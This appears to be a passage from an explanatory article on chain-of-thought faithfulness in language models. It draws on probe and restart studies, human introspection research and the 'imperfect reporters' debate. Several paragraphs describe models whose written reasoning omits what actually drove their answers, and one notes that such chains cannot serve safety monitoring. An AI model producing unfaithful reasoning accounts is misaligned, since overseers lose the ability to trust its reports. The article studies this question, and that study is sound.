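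The arithmetic problems behind those figures had altered numbers, while the others had false statements, so Jia and Mu tried each kind of change on both easy and hard problems. Altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5 percent of cases on harder arithmetic, while false statements did so in only 6.5 percent of cases on school arithmetic. Difficulty evidently mattered far more than the kind of change.

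Their test shows whether the text affects the answer but, as Jia and Mu say, not whether the text reports everything the network computed. Following a wrong step isn't a sign of good reasoning either, since a careful person would hope to notice the mistake. A small model with reasoning training was less likely to be misled by a wrong step.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters. They trained a probe, a small additional network, to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through the chain. On multiple-choice questions that mainly required recall, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, well before a reader of the text could. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved as the text went on. Stopping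 each model once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80 percent on the recall questions but only 30 percent on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

In the same study, Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and apparent realisations occurred almost only in answers during which the probe's prediction shifted a great deal. This counts against the claim by Kambhampati and colleagues that an "aha moment" corresponds to no change of state inside a model, although the shift and the words didn't reliably come at the same point.

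Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small Qwen3 models 50 times from each point in a chain of reasoning to see how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice suggested, in nearly the same words, that there might be an error. The first suggestion made no difference, but the second led the model to discover a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52 to 94 percent. Chains for problems from the AIME competition nearly always had at least one step that mattered, while chains for easier problems were less likely to have one. Other language models that read the text were poor at identifying the important steps.

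Du and colleagues also conclude that larger models and thinking modes help mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". Their evidence is that the chance of success was already high at the start. But each restart let the model write the rest of its chain, so this doesn't show that the model could have reached the answer without writing it.

Theory gives a reason to expect the chain to matter on some hard problems. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that if you replace a model's chain with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, the model can do no better than the limit for that task without a chain, whatever its training. Success on problems made up entirely of dependent steps therefore depends on what the chain contains. The maze result need not conflict with this, because finding a path on a small grid may not require so many dependent steps.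 Even *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), which places most of the reasoning inside the network, accepts that written steps can be part of it when a task requires them.

Outsiders can't easily repeat these tests on the most capable models. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their reasoning models' raw chains of thought private.

### What people say about their reasons

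People are often wrong about their own reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the evidence in a 1977 paper. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

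In another study, students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight questions like this, memorising related word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. When explaining their answers, the students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

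Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it. Observers who only heard a description of an experiment tended to give the same explanations as its participants. If the participants had been reporting something only they could observe, we would expect their explanations to have been more accurate than the observers'.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated what they call choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used a conjuring trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the rejected photograph, such as the woman's earrings.

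In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tried a similar trick with logic problems, which require reasoning in a way that choosing a face doesn't. Participants first wrote arguments for their answers. Later they judged arguments that supposedly came from other people, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't recognize their own argument rejected it. This is good evidence that people judge their own arguments less strictly than other people's, although it doesn't show that the participants had misreported how they reached their answers.

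All these people explained themselves afterwards, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before it answers, so the closer human comparison is thinking aloud or working on scrap paper. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that what people say they are thinking during a task is much more trustworthy than their later explanations. Kambhampati and colleagues make a similar distinction, and cite Nisbett and Wilson only on explanations given afterwards. The shoppers' explanations are more like the tidy summaries that companies publish in place of the raw chain of thought.

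### The "imperfect reporters" argument

Some defenders of language models argue that unfaithful chains of thought don't count against models, since people misreport their reasoning too. This is the parity argument again, and it is sound within limits. The shoppers could reason even though they gave false accounts of their decisions, so a false account doesn't prove that someone can't reason.

But a chain that is no more reliable than a shopper's explanation can't be good evidence that a model reasons, either. Anyone who defends unfaithful chains by pointing to human failings therefore can't cite a published chain as evidence, as Bubeck did when he said that OpenAI's model reasons like a human. Our belief that the shoppers can reason comes from what they do in the rest of their lives, not from how they explained their choice of stockings.

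The argument also doesn't help someone who reads a model's chain of thought to find out whether the model is safe. A chain that leaves out what actually led to the answer doesn't serve that purpose, no matter how poorly people would explain their own reasoning.

Jessica, in *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, a May 2026 post on Columbia University's statistics blog, objects to the argument on other grounds. (She gives only her first name; Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, is one of the blog's regular authors.) She writes that we have no solid reason to think that similar processes produce human and machine reports, so the fact that both are imperfect doesn't make them alike. She adds that we have words such as "reasoning" and "belief" partly because we notice, in ourselves, a difference between really thinking and going through the motions,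 an experience left out when we compare people with machines by their outputs.

Her point about processes shows that we can't infer that models think as we do just because people and models both give bad reports of their reasoning. It doesn't refute the parity argument, which doesn't require the processes to be alike.

Jessica's point about experience is better at explaining how we came to have these words than at settling where they apply. People first knew heat by feeling it, but we can now measure the heat of a furnace with an instrument that feels nothing. Reasoning might turn out to be similar, if what matters is how conclusions depend on premises. It is harder to say what would be left of "desire" without the experience. The human studies are also a problem for any test based on inner experience, since the shoppers presumably felt that they were comparing the quality of the stockings.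 Jessica grants that people can't always report their reasoning faithfully. Her aim is to explain why such words fit machines awkwardly, and she tells a reader that she isn't asking anyone to stop using them that way.

### Results, reasons and reliability

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI wants models to solve important problems and speed up research. "It's more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do," he said. He has a strong case for answers that we can check. Anyone can check a proposed path through a maze, and a path that reaches the goal without crossing a wall is correct even if the model wrote nonsense first.

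Melanie Mitchell thinks that whether it matters how a system reaches an answer depends on the use. She cites AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which works even though nobody knows which statistical patterns it relies on. But she also wants "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust these systems in fields where they can't verify the results.

Suppose we check 100 of a model's answers in a row and all are right. We can then be fairly confident that it is wrong less than 3 percent of the time on similar questions, because a model with that error rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of a perfect run (0.97¹⁰⁰). But it is hard to know which other questions are similar. If the model relied on a shortcut, as some did on the ConceptARC puzzles, the shortcut may fail on the next question even if that question looks the same to us. Knowing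 how the model got the first 100 right would help us predict where it will fail.

The right reason in this sense doesn't have to be a human one, since a general method that people never use would serve just as well. We also can't rely on the chain of thought to tell us the reason. Mitchell told the magazine that the text may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer, and that much of it can be removed. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust should come from checking the solution, either directly or with a separate program. That is good advice when the solution can be checked, but Mitchell is worried about cases where it can't. In those cases we would need evidence from inside the network, or from tests designed to make the likely shortcuts fail.

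Tal Linzen wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whatever we call it, and tests of that sort can check for this. The Arizona State models trained on mazes with narrow corridors and no loops also had to solve cave-like mazes with open chambers. The model trained on correct records solved none of these, and the model trained on shuffled records solved 11.7 percent, although A* finds a path whenever there is one. We can tell from these answers that neither model had learned to apply the algorithm reliably, without deciding what their records meant.
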